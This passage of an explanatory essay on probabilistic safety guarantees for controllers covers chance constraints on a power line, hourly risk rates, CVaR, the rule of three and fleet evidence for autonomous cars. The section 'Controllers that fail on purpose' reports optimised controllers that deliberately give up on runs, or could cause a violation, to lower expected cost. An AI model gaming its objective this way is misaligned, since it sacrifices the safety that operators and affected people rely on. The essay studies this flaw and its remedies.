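Suppose an operator has 1,000 recorded trajectories of one hour each and may leave ten outside the tube. A storm that produces extreme errors at all twelve steps uses up one of the ten exceptions. If the operator divided the ten equally among the twelve steps, each step would get less than one exception, and the tube would have to be wider. In simulations, Calafiore found that the joint method needed smaller margins than dividing the risk with Boole's inequality, with no loss of observed safety.

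The certificate is "distribution-free", meaning that it does not assume a normal distribution and allows any correlation within a trajectory. Recorded and future trajectories must still be independent draws from the same distribution, so the operator would have to recalibrate the tube if the weather or demand patterns changed.

Calafiore's basic certificate covers one planning horizon. He extends it to a finite deployment by adding up the risks of all the plans, again using Boole's inequality. If the yearly risk on the line is limited to 1%, each plan can have a risk of about 9.5 in a hundred million. This is the same figure as before, but it now applies to a whole horizon instead of a single step. Certifying it with 99.9999% confidence would take about 145 million independent error trajectories, even with the simplest kind of tube. Calafiore states that the method offers no hard guarantee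 over an infinite horizon unless the designer adds a robust backup controller.

### Ten seconds on a robot

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied trajectory-level constraints on real hardware. Their theory allows a limit on the probability of any violation during an episode, but in practice that limit tended to stall learning, possibly because a single yes-or-no result per episode gives the learner too little information. They therefore limited the expected number of unsafe steps, which by Boole's inequality also limits the probability of any violation. The learner can still distribute this risk in any way over the episode.

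The researchers trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, with limits on the height of its body and, for walking, on its tilt and balance. They also trained a small drone to avoid moving obstacles. In simulation, the humanoid's walking policy violated its limits in far fewer episodes than one trained without the constraint, and eventually earned a comparable reward. The drone's policy kept a low violation rate throughout training. Both robots then ran the learned policies without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that approached it. For squatting, ordinary training with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as training with the constraint, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task.

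Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some of the assumptions in their proofs, including the required number of trial runs. The constraint covers the closed loop for only one episode, which lasted ten seconds. An eight-hour working day contains 2,880 such periods. If the robot had a 1% chance of a violation in each, an average of about 29 periods a day would contain one.

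### Hourly rates

If a controller has no planned end date, the bound must be a rate instead of a total. Civil aviation and industrial safety engineering both use hourly rates. US and European guidance for large passenger aircraft requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", meaning an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic control systems, sorts safety functions that operate continuously into four levels. The rate of dangerous failures must be below one per 100,000 hours at level 1, the least demanding, and below one per 100 million hours at level 4.

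If an operator applied these rates directly to overloads on the line, with a new Gaussian error at every step, the plans would be:

| Highest permitted rate of overloads | ε per five-minute step | Margin | Highest planned flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 hours (IEC 61508, level 1) | 8.3 in ten million | 19.2 MW | 80.8 MW |
| 1% a year, or about 1 per 870,000 hours | 9.5 in a hundred million | 20.8 MW | 79.2 MW |
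| 1 per 100 million hours (IEC 61508, level 4) | 8.3 in ten billion | 24.1 MW | 75.9 MW |
| 1 per billion hours (aviation) | 8.3 in a hundred billion | 25.6 MW | 74.4 MW |

The yearly risk of 1% would satisfy only the least demanding level of IEC 61508. Meeting the aviation rate, which is 10,000 times lower than the rate in the first row, takes just 6.4 MW more, but only if the bell curve is still accurate more than six standard deviations from its centre.

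The comparison is also stricter than the standards require, because their limits apply to dangerous or catastrophic failures, and a constraint violation may be neither. If one overload in a thousand led to a blackout, an operator who wanted at most one blackout per billion hours could accept one overload per million hours.

When every step has the same risk, an hourly rate is a per-step budget in different units, but it does not change if the designer shortens the step. Over 30 years, one failure per billion hours amounts to a probability of about 0.03%. Aviation rules combine a target rate with a hard requirement that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

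*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes quantitative guarantees of this kind for AI systems. Its framework has three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification within the model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of a violation. The framework is a research agenda, not a tested standard, and in 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop it. The proof has the same weakness as the learned barrier function, because it applies to the real system only as far as the model represents that system accurately.

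### Who uses up the risk, and what happens afterwards

Critics object that a single bound on total risk does not specify how the risk is distributed. If a network of twenty lines has a yearly risk budget of 1%, the cheapest way to meet it may put most of the risk on one line, and therefore on the town that line serves. A yearly bound also allows most of the risk to fall within a few winter evenings.

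Proponents can answer by adding limits within the total, such as a cap on risk for each line or each month. With Gaussian errors these limits require little extra margin, since lowering the risk tenfold takes less than 2 MW. Somebody still has to decide how to divide the risk fairly, because neither the total nor the optimisation determines that.

The second part of the objection is that, in the formulation of Cordiano and colleagues, the optimal policy disregards the constraint once it has broken it. In their simulation, a vehicle that hit the obstacle continued along the lowest-cost path, which partly explains why its cost was lower than the MPC controller's. On the line, after an overload on 3 January, the controller could ignore the limit until the end of December, and it might even gain by causing that first overload deliberately.

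One reply is to count every violation, not only the first. If the operator limits the expected number of overloads in a year to 0.01, the probability of any overload is at most 1%, and a penalty for each further overload makes the controller keep avoiding them after the first. Mestres and colleagues used this kind of limit on their robots. The limit is more conservative when overloads cluster.

Alternatively, the approval could end with the first violation. The memory variable would then also switch control to a human operator or a fallback controller, and the 1% would be the probability that the line loses its unattended status within the year. This works only if the operator or fallback controller is ready to take over at any moment.

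Neither reply covers a controller that has reached a risky state without violating a constraint. In the stormy winter, the line faces a 9% risk even though it has never been overloaded. An operator who does not want to continue at that risk needs a second limit, on the risk from the current state. If errors are unbounded, the line will sometimes be in a state from which no plan meets that limit, so the approval must also specify what the controller does then.

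## What a violation costs

How strictly an operator needs to limit violations depends largely on whether they can be undone. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reversible from irreversible violations. If an office reaches 26 °C in summer instead of the intended 23 °C, the cooling system can bring the temperature back down without lasting harm. If an airline saves fuel with a flight plan that leads to a crash, no later action can repair the damage.

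Violations on power grids can be reversible or irreversible. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1388* (2016), which covers the connection of large consumers to the grid, sets no time limit for operation in Continental Europe between 49 and 51 Hz, and a limit of 30 minutes between 51 and 51.5 Hz. A short excursion into the upper range is therefore reversible. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was not reversible in the same sense, because restarting the grid could not give people back the day they had lost. According to the trade publication Power Peak Digest, operators restored the Portuguese transmission system almost twelve hours after the collapse and the Spanish one after more than fifteen.

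Some violations are harmless individually but leave damage that adds up. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* gives the example of wind turbine blades, which reach their planned fatigue life only if high stress does not occur too often.

An irreversible violation can happen only once, so the most useful figure is the probability that it ever happens. A reversible one can recur, so its frequency, size and duration matter more. Even an advocate of hard constraints could accept a soft one for the warm office. Advocates of per-step budgets would accept ε = 0.1% for a line that carries 101 MW for five minutes, and advocates of hard constraints might agree if something else reliably stopped the overload from spreading. The main justification for a per-step budget is that the controller can correct a violation at the next step. It cannot do so in a cascading outage, in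 which each failure overloads further equipment, so the remaining options are a hard constraint or a very strict whole-deployment bound. The dispute over dispatch is therefore partly about how often an overload turns into a cascade.

### From violation to harm

Let q be the probability that a violation leads to harm. The risk of harm at each step is then

Pr(harm) = Pr(violation) × Pr(harm, given a violation) = εq

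Suppose the line has an overload probability of ε = 0.1% per step and a protective relay, which disconnects the line before an overload can damage it or spread. If the relay fails in one overload out of 10,000, q is 0.01% and the risk of harm is one in ten million per step, or about 1% over the 105,120 steps in a year. The line would still overload about 105 times a year, but nearly all of these overloads would be harmless.

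This calculation favours per-step budgets. A yearly limit of 1% on overloads requires a planned flow of 79.2 MW or less, while a yearly limit of about 1% on harm permits 87.6 MW. The operator gains 8.4 MW by relying on the relay.

However, q may change when ε does. Suppose the relay plays no part and harm occurs only if the flow exceeds 110 MW. With the usual Gaussian error, a plan of 87.6 MW leads to such a flow about once in 90 million steps. Raising ε to 5% raises the plan to 93.4 MW, and a harmful flow then occurs about once in 59,000 steps, or nearly twice a year. Overloads become fifty times as frequent, but harm becomes about 1,500 times as frequent, because large overloads make up a greater share of the total. An operator who measures q at a low ε therefore cannot assume the same q at a higher one.

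### When the violation and the failure share a cause

The formula εq is always correct if q is the probability of harm given a violation. Operators are more likely to know how often the relay fails in general, for example from routine tests. The two figures are equal only if the relay is as likely to fail during an overload as at other times.

Suppose the controller and the relay read the same sensor, which understates the flow 0.01% of the time. Whenever it does, the controller overloads the line and the relay does not react. The relay would still pass 99.99% of tests run at random times, and the total overload probability could still be 0.1%. But one overload in ten would lead to harm, instead of one in 10,000, and the expected number of harmful steps in a year would rise from 0.0105 to 10.5.

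If only 1% of the relay's failures have a cause that also overloads the line, and the rest are independent of overloads, the yearly risk of harm rises from about 1% to 11%. If an operator knows only that ε is 0.1% and that the relay fails 0.01% of the time, the risk of an overload and a relay failure at the same step could be anything up to 0.01%. Giving the relay its own sensor removes one shared cause, but a storm or a software fault may still cause both.

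The Iberian blackout shows how protection can fail to contain a violation. According to Digital Substation, another trade publication, the grid had met the N-1 criterion in all of that morning's coordination calculations. The violation was excessive voltage, which caused large solar and other renewable plants to begin disconnecting. More than 700 MW was lost in the Badajoz region, and almost 1,000 MW more across five provinces in the next two seconds. As the voltage rose above 435 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt network, the disconnections became self-reinforcing. Equipment that automatically cuts off customers to save the rest of the grid activated too late to stop the collapse.

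Multiplying the failure rates of separate protective devices would have missed this risk, because one voltage rise affected many plants at once and their disconnection made the problem worse. But the blackout does not provide a general value for q. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in how voltage was regulated. Maturana and Blackburn (2026), reporting on the expert panel's findings for Euronews, also mention that the Iberian system could not control excessive voltage.

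### When soft constraints are enough

A soft constraint is usually enough if every violation is reversible and its harm grows roughly in proportion to its size and duration. The operator can then assign a penalty to violations and let the controller weigh it against other objectives. Room temperature is a good example. A hard limit on it would also be impractical in many buildings, because a heating system cannot always keep up with an unexpected cold spell.

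The penalty weight for a violation is difficult to choose because the person setting it does not know in advance how much violation will result. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, point out that the same weight can lead to different amounts of discomfort in different weather, buildings and heating systems.

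One proposal is to set a budget for violations in kelvin-hours, which are calculated by multiplying how far the temperature is outside its range by how long it stays there. One degree too warm for two hours and four degrees too warm for half an hour both count as two kelvin-hours. The controller compares the total with the budget at every step. It relaxes the temperature limits when the total is below the budget and tightens them again when the total is above it.

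In a simulation of a building with one heating zone, Shi and Jones set a violation budget equivalent to an average excess of 0.02 °C. Their controller used 31.9% less energy and produced 36.2% fewer kelvin-hours of violation than the building's default controller. They then ran it in an occupied home for three six-day periods, and the average violation stayed close to or below the budget. The method is not proven to stay within the budget, but a small overrun in a home does little harm.

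The same budget treats many small overloads and one large one alike, so it would suit the power line only if overloads caused gradual wear.

### Limits on the average frequency of violations

Other criteria limit how much of the time a system may be outside its range. European grid rules, for example, allow the frequency in Continental Europe to be more than 0.05 Hz away from 50 Hz for up to 15,000 minutes a year, or about 2.9% of the time.

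Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2024), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, build a controller around a criterion of this type. It keeps a running account, αₜ, which it updates at each step:

αₜ = αₜ₋₁ + η(α − vₜ)

Here α is the permitted share of violations, η is a positive constant, and vₜ is 1 if there is a violation and 0 otherwise. With α = 5%, which a European standard suggests for buildings, one violation lowers the balance by as much as nineteen steps without a violation raise it. A higher balance lets the controller plan less cautiously. When the balance reaches zero, a backup controller takes over.

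Adding up the updates gives

average share of violations after t steps = α + (α₀ − αₜ)/(ηt)

As long as αₜ never falls below some fixed level, any excess over α shrinks towards zero as t grows. The argument requires no probability distribution for the disturbances, a large advantage over chance constraints, but it does require a backup controller that keeps violations rare enough whenever that controller runs for long. In a building, the ordinary industrial controller can usually do this.

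Shi and colleagues tested the method in three simulated buildings and an occupied campus building. With the 5% limit, it used 11% to 30% less energy than the default controllers, including 20.5% less in the campus building. Compared with looser limits, the 5% limit raised energy use by only 3% to 5% and cut violations by 40% to 80%.

This kind of controller learns how cautious to be from its own violations, so it is suitable only where violations are reversible. The criterion also allows violations to cluster. An average violation rate of 0.1% permits 105 overloaded steps a year on the line, which could all occur in a single stretch of almost nine hours. A fault that causes one overload followed by a blackout would hardly affect the average.

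### Rare disasters and average cost

A limit on expected cost can fail in a similar way. Suppose an operator counts each megawatt of overload in one step as one unit of cost, and limits the expected cost to 50 units a year. One controller causes small overloads totaling 40 units every year. Another causes no overloads in 999 years out of 1,000, but in the remaining year it causes a cascading outage totaling 40,000 units. Both have an expected cost of 40 units a year, so both meet the limit. Wang and colleagues observe that low costs at other times can offset the cost of entering an unsafe region.

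A much smaller budget can rule out the second controller, because the probability of any violation cannot exceed the expected cost when every violation costs at least one unit. A budget of 50 therefore gives no useful bound on that probability. Mestres and colleagues stress that a limit on probability does not limit expected cost in the same way, so a controller whose violations cluster in a few runs can meet the first limit and still exceed the second.

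The usual measure of rare, costly outcomes is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a set share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years. At that level, the first controller has a CVaR of 40. The second has a CVaR of 4,000, because its worst ten years in 1,000 consist of one disaster and nine years with no cost. A CVaR limit of 50 would exclude the second controller.

If the disaster happened once in 100,000 years and cost 4 million units, the CVaR for the worst 1% of years would still be 4,000. An operator who considers one enormous disaster worse than a hundred smaller ones needs to calculate CVaR over a smaller share of the worst years or set a separate limit on disasters.

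CVaR takes account of the size of an overload, whereas a chance constraint counts an overload of 1 MW the same as one of 50 MW. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CVaR as a conservative bound on value at risk, the level that costs exceed with only a given probability. For the line, a CVaR constraint requires that the average flow in the worst 0.1% of steps not exceed 100 MW. With Gaussian errors, this permits a planned flow of 86.5 MW, slightly below the 87.6 MW that the chance constraint permits.

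The two requirements differ more when very large errors are possible. Suppose one step in 10,000 has an error of 60 MW. The chance constraint still permits 87.5 MW, since these steps use only a tenth of the allowed violations. The CVaR limit lowers the plan to about 81.8 MW because it depends on the size of the errors. The 60 MW errors would still overload the line, so the operator would also need to know whether the line could survive the overload.

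Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured CVaR for controllers trained with five standard safe-learning algorithms. The controllers steered simulated robots past hazards in three navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per run. The average cost in the worst tenth of 100 test runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these controllers also exceeded the budget on average, so the violations could have been found from mean cost alone. The clearest exception had a mean cost of 19 but averaged 139 in its worst tenth of runs, and it also performed its task poorly.

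Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, some of which targeted the tail directly. On one of the navigation tasks, none of the configurations they measured brought the tail within budget, and the stricter ones mostly stopped the robot from doing its task. For simulated walking and running robots with speed limits, several methods achieved both a safe tail and good performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when runs that are both safe and successful are common, but their experiments cannot rule out other differences between the tasks as the explanation. A regulator can use CVaR to reject a controller, but designers may not be able to build one that meets a low CVaR limit.

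CVaR is also hard to estimate for extremely rare events. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory to extrapolate the far tail from less extreme observations. This helps only if the largest losses follow the same pattern as the moderate ones. Losses from a cascade may not, because a cascade begins when the grid stops behaving normally.

### Controllers that fail on purpose

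A controller can meet a limit on the probability of failure and still plan to fail in some runs. Schmid and colleagues show this for the usual form of whole-deployment bound, where the controller minimises the expected cost of all runs while keeping a stated share of them safe. If failed runs have a low cost, the controller can reduce the expected cost by using its entire allowance for failure.

Suppose a delivery robot must succeed in 60% of its runs. A long route always succeeds and uses 16 units of energy, while staying near the start uses 1 unit and counts as a failure. The robot could take the long route in 60% of runs and give up in the rest, using an average of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 1 = 10 units. It could also always try a shortcut that succeeds 60% of the time, using 14 units when it succeeds and 7 when it fails, for an average of 11.2. Under the standard formulation, giving up in 40%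 of runs is better because it uses less energy on average, even though each successful delivery uses more.

Schmid and colleagues observed this behaviour in a simulated robot that had 15 steps to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Random disturbances affected its position and steering, and its cost was its total speed. The required probability of success was 60%. The standard controller sometimes kept the robot near the start, and otherwise took it along a long, safe route. Over 1,000 simulations, the average cost of its successful runs was 21.8, compared with 19.7 for a controller that minimised only the cost of successful runs.

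They also compared the two controllers on four obstacle layouts. Failed runs had an average cost of less than 1 unit under the standard controller and between 4.1 and 6.9 under the alternative, which failed during real attempts to reach the target. The alternative reduced the cost of successful runs by 1% to 24%. The standard controller had the lower cost in every layout when all runs were counted, so it met its objective. In a further test, allowing it more failures did not lower the cost of its successful runs and only made it give up more often.

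Schmid and colleagues consider a trade-off between cost and violations acceptable when the violations are reversible. When they are irreversible, they argue that the cost of a failed run should not count, since the fuel an airline saves when an aircraft crashes is irrelevant. The equivalent mistake on a grid would be to count only the cost of generation, because a blackout would then appear as a saving in fuel.

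The size of this incentive depends on the permitted risk. With a 1% yearly allowance, abandoning one year in a hundred saves only about 1% of the average cost, far less than in an experiment that allows 40% of runs to fail. The saving could be larger if the controller abandoned the most expensive years, which are probably when people need electricity most. Deliberate violations would also undermine the εq calculation, because the controller might choose them when the protection is unusually likely to fail.

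If the objective excluded only failed runs, a robot facing a high-cost journey could improve its score by crashing. Schmid and colleagues remove this advantage by also excluding successful runs above a certain cost, which then count toward neither the objective nor the required share of successes. They add the cost so far to the state, which lets them calculate the best policy by dynamic programming.

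Because excluded runs do not affect the score, policies that differ in safety can score equally well. In a small example with a required success rate of 25%, one optimal policy succeeds 25% of the time and another 50%. A second optimisation can select the safest optimal policy, and Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ambiguity of this sort in their longer simulations. The exclusion also means that the score does not reward the controller for improving its worst-scoring successful runs.

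The method is also limited by computation because, like Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, it needs a grid that grows rapidly with the number of variables. Even the robot, with two position variables and one for accumulated cost, needed more than 560,000 cells. Reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but it took 91 to 132 minutes, and its successful runs accumulated higher costs in three of the four layouts. Schmid and colleagues tested both approaches only in two-dimensional simulations, which are much simpler than a power network. Their remedy also does not change the permitted failure rate, so the robot may still fail in 40% of its runs.

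## Whether very small probabilities can be demonstrated

Irreversible violations call for the strictest limits, which are also the hardest to check. A designer can promise that the yearly risk of an overload is below 1%, but whoever approves the controller needs evidence. The most direct evidence is a long record without overloads.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller completes n independent trials without a failure. If it fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

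(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the line, it gives the following requirements:

| Claim | Overload-free record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At most 0.1% per step | 3,000 steps, or 10 days |
| At most one in a million per step | 3 million steps, or 28.5 years |
| At most 1% a year | 300 years |
| At most one overload per billion hours | 342,000 years |

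In one year, 300 similar lines could supply the evidence that the yearly risk is at most 1%, provided their overloads are independent. A controller with a true yearly risk of only 0.1% could still fail, because it has a 26% chance of at least one overload in 300 line-years. One overload raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the regulator would need about 470 line-years of evidence.

The first row of the table supports per-step budgets, because an operator can check them quickly. A controller that runs at exactly 0.1% is expected to have 105 overloads in a year, enough for the operator to estimate the rate to within about 20% if the overloads are independent. If they come in storms of 29, the year contains only three or four independent events and the estimate is very rough.

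### The limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long aircraft software would have to be tested to measure a very small failure probability. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy of the system would take 1,141,550 years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

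Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats the failure rate as a random quantity. An observer starts with a prior distribution for the rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing useful and then sees no failures for a period t₀,

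Pr(no failure in a further period t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After one year without an overload, this observer gives the line a 50% chance of another year without one. A 99% chance requires 99 such years. The rule of three requires 300 because it puts an upper bound on the failure rate, whereas this formula averages over the possible rates.

Testers normally fix the faults they find, but this improves reliability only slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which a nearly twelvefold increase in total test time raised the estimated time to the next failure less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so test results from before the fix are weaker evidence about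 the new version.

An operator might try to shorten the test by splitting the probability of harm into an overload probability of 0.1% per step and a relay failure rate of one in 10,000. About 3,000 overload-free steps and 30,000 successful relay tests would support each figure separately. But multiplying them assumes that the two events are independent, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, even for programs written by separate teams. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

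*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) contains the best-known calculation for cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Estimating a lower fatality rate with the same relative precision would take even longer.

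The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect. Littlewood and Strigini revisit the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, that others had attributed to them.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian assessor needs less testing if there are already good reasons to expect a low failure rate. Inspections, simulations and proofs can provide such reasons, but they rarely justify a complete prior distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that, when testing produces few or no failures, the result is very sensitive to the assumptions the assessor uses to complete the prior.

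Conservative Bayesian inference avoids these extra assumptions. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method finds which prior distribution consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic result (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the line's yearly risk is at most 0.1%, and wants to become 95% confident that it is at most 1%. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1% and the remaining 10% just above 1%, where an inadequate controller has the best chance of going unnoticed. After n years without an overload, the confidence is

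0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

Confidence reaches 95% after 83 years instead of 300. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, reaching 95% takes 326 years, so the reduction comes almost entirely from the initial belief.

That belief also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten earlier controllers all met the 0.1% target, the probability that the next one will meet it is therefore about 92%. But by the rule of three, showing that each earlier controller met the target would have taken 3,000 years.

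Later work relaxes other assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow a failure in one test to change the probability of failure in the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine the effect of records that lack detail, using the example of a car's safety monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the log does not distinguish these two kinds of failure, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A grid operator's log would have the same defect if it recorded "controller errors" without separating unnecessary reductions in flow from missed overloads.

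Salako and Muhammad also describe gathering the evidence in stages, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. The operator deploys a few units first and uses their safe operation to justify the next, larger stage. The risk is most uncertain in the early stages, when few people are exposed to it.

### Simulation and rare events

A controller that acts only every five minutes is unusually easy to test in simulation. If a computer simulates each step in 0.1 seconds, it covers 300 years of operation in about five weeks. Butler and Finelli accepted that this can work for very slow systems but doubted that it would help much in practice, because slower systems usually need more computation per step and the tester also has to decide whether each output is correct. By 2011, according to Littlewood and Strigini, computers had become fast and cheap enough for very long simulated tests.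 Doubt remains about the test software and the rule for telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

Importance sampling makes rare events faster to simulate. The tester draws errors from a distribution in which large ones are common, then weights each overload by how much less likely it would have been under the original distribution. Under the 80 MW plan, a Gaussian error causes an overload once in 3.5 million steps. Estimating that probability to within 20% would take about 335 million ordinary draws, but only about 550 if the tester moves the centre of the error distribution from zero to 20 MW.

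However, each weight depends on the assumed probability of an error that the operator may never have observed. The 550 draws estimate very precisely what the bell curve implies, but they give no information about whether real errors follow that curve. The method of Lukashevich and colleagues for power networks depends on the same kind of assumption.

Simulation gives stronger evidence that a controller is unsafe than that it is safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver, and found that the system had only 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested. When crashes are this frequent, moderate errors in the simulator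 would hardly affect the conclusion. Approving a good system, however, requires confidence that the simulator reproduces the rarest events accurately.

### Evidence from fleets

A large fleet can accumulate mileage in a few years that a test programme could not. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's autonomous cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, cars run by its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). That is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

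*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. The calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

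The evidence is much stronger for more frequent events. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction. This implies about 185 actual crashes against 1,026 expected ones, enough for a fairly precise comparison. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, it reports 55 fewer, a 95% reduction, which implies about three actual crashes. With so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the human benchmark were exactly right. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, using a smaller sample of 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

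A thousand lines with the same controller would accumulate 300 line-years in under four months. But a storm or software fault can affect many lines at once, and when that happens they don't count as a thousand independent lines. The operator would also have to gather this record while people still supervised the controller, because the record is meant to justify removing those supervisors. If they stepped in before an overload, someone would have to judge what the controller would have done without them.

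### What a sample can guarantee

An operator can also use recorded forecast errors to set the margin itself. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for doing this without assuming a bell curve, requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that past and future errors would have been equally likely in any other order. A new error is then as likely as any of the N recorded errors to be the largest of them all. If the margin equals the largest recorded error,

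Pr(the new error exceeds the margin) ≤ 1/(N + 1)

With 999 recorded errors, this is 0.1%. The figure is an average over all the records the operator might have collected. If large errors happen to be missing from the operator's own record, the margin is too small and the actual violation probability is higher than 0.1%.

The scenario approach treats this as a second probability. Let V be the actual violation probability of the margin that a particular record produces. For independent errors with a continuous distribution,

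Pr(V > ε) = (1 − ε)^N

The chance that the record was misleading is usually written β or δ, and 1 − β is the confidence. With 999 recorded errors, there is a 37% chance that V is above 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that V is at most 0.1% needs 2,995 recorded errors. For N recorded errors, setting β to 5% gives a limit on V of ε ≈ 3/N, so the sample bound is equivalent to the rule of three.

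The stated risk and its confidence level matter together. A 1% yearly risk at 95% confidence leaves up to a 5% chance that the stated risk is wrong, which is larger than the risk itself. Raising the confidence takes relatively little extra data, because the required sample grows only with ln(1/β), where β is the chance that the stated risk is wrong. Going from 95% to 99.9999% takes 4.6 times as much data. According to Calafiore, the operator cannot tell after calibration whether the record was misleading.

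A very small ε is much harder to demonstrate. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control Based on Sample Statistics* (Priore and Oishi, 2023) derives a bound that uses only the mean and standard deviation of N independent samples. As the margin grows, the bound on the violation probability falls towards 1/(N + 1) but never below it. With a year of data on the line, this floor is about 9.5 in a million, a hundred times the per-step budget for a 1% yearly risk. A larger margin may well make the line safer, but the operator cannot prove this from the sample. To certify a lower probability, the operator needs more data or an assumption about the tail.

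The guarantees also depend on how the designer uses the data. Calafiore requires designers to fix the model, the feedback rule and all tuning choices before they look at the calibration record, or to account for those choices in the bound. A designer who tries twenty designs on the same record and reports the best one cannot claim the confidence level that applies to a single design.

### Heavy tails and changing conditions

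The simplest assumption about the tail is that it follows a bell curve, and an error in that assumption matters more the smaller the probability. Suppose the line's forecast errors still have a standard deviation of 4 MW but follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often.

| Margin | Overload probability per step, Gaussian errors | Overload probability per step, Student t errors | Ratio |
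|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 MW | 5% | 4% | 0.8 |
| 12.4 MW | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 19.0 MW | 1 in a million | 0.13% | 1,300 |
| 20.0 MW | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.11% | 3,700 |

At a 5% budget, the Gaussian assumption slightly overstates the overload probability. At five standard deviations, it understates that probability by a factor of about 3,700, and the line would have 111 overloads a year instead of about one every 33 years. The "hard" plan of 80 MW would then perform about as well as a chance constraint with ε = 0.1%. Limiting the yearly risk to 1% would require a margin of about 212 MW, more than twice the line's capacity.

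An operator would notice a tail this heavy, because the largest error in a year would typically be several times the roughly 17 MW expected with Gaussian errors. A cause that has not yet appeared in the record is more dangerous. If a rare combination of faults overloads the line once every 30 years on average, it adds about 3 percentage points to the yearly probability of an overload, and there is a 72% chance that ten years of data contain no example of it.

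Even a perfectly known distribution can change, which statisticians call distribution shift. If new wind farms raise the standard deviation of the error from 4 to 5 MW, a margin designed for ε = 0.1% allows overloads in about 0.7% of steps, nearly seven times as many as intended. The 20 MW margin then covers four standard deviations instead of five, so overloads become about 110 times as frequent, or three a year. Strict criteria are therefore the most sensitive to changing conditions, as they are to heavy tails.

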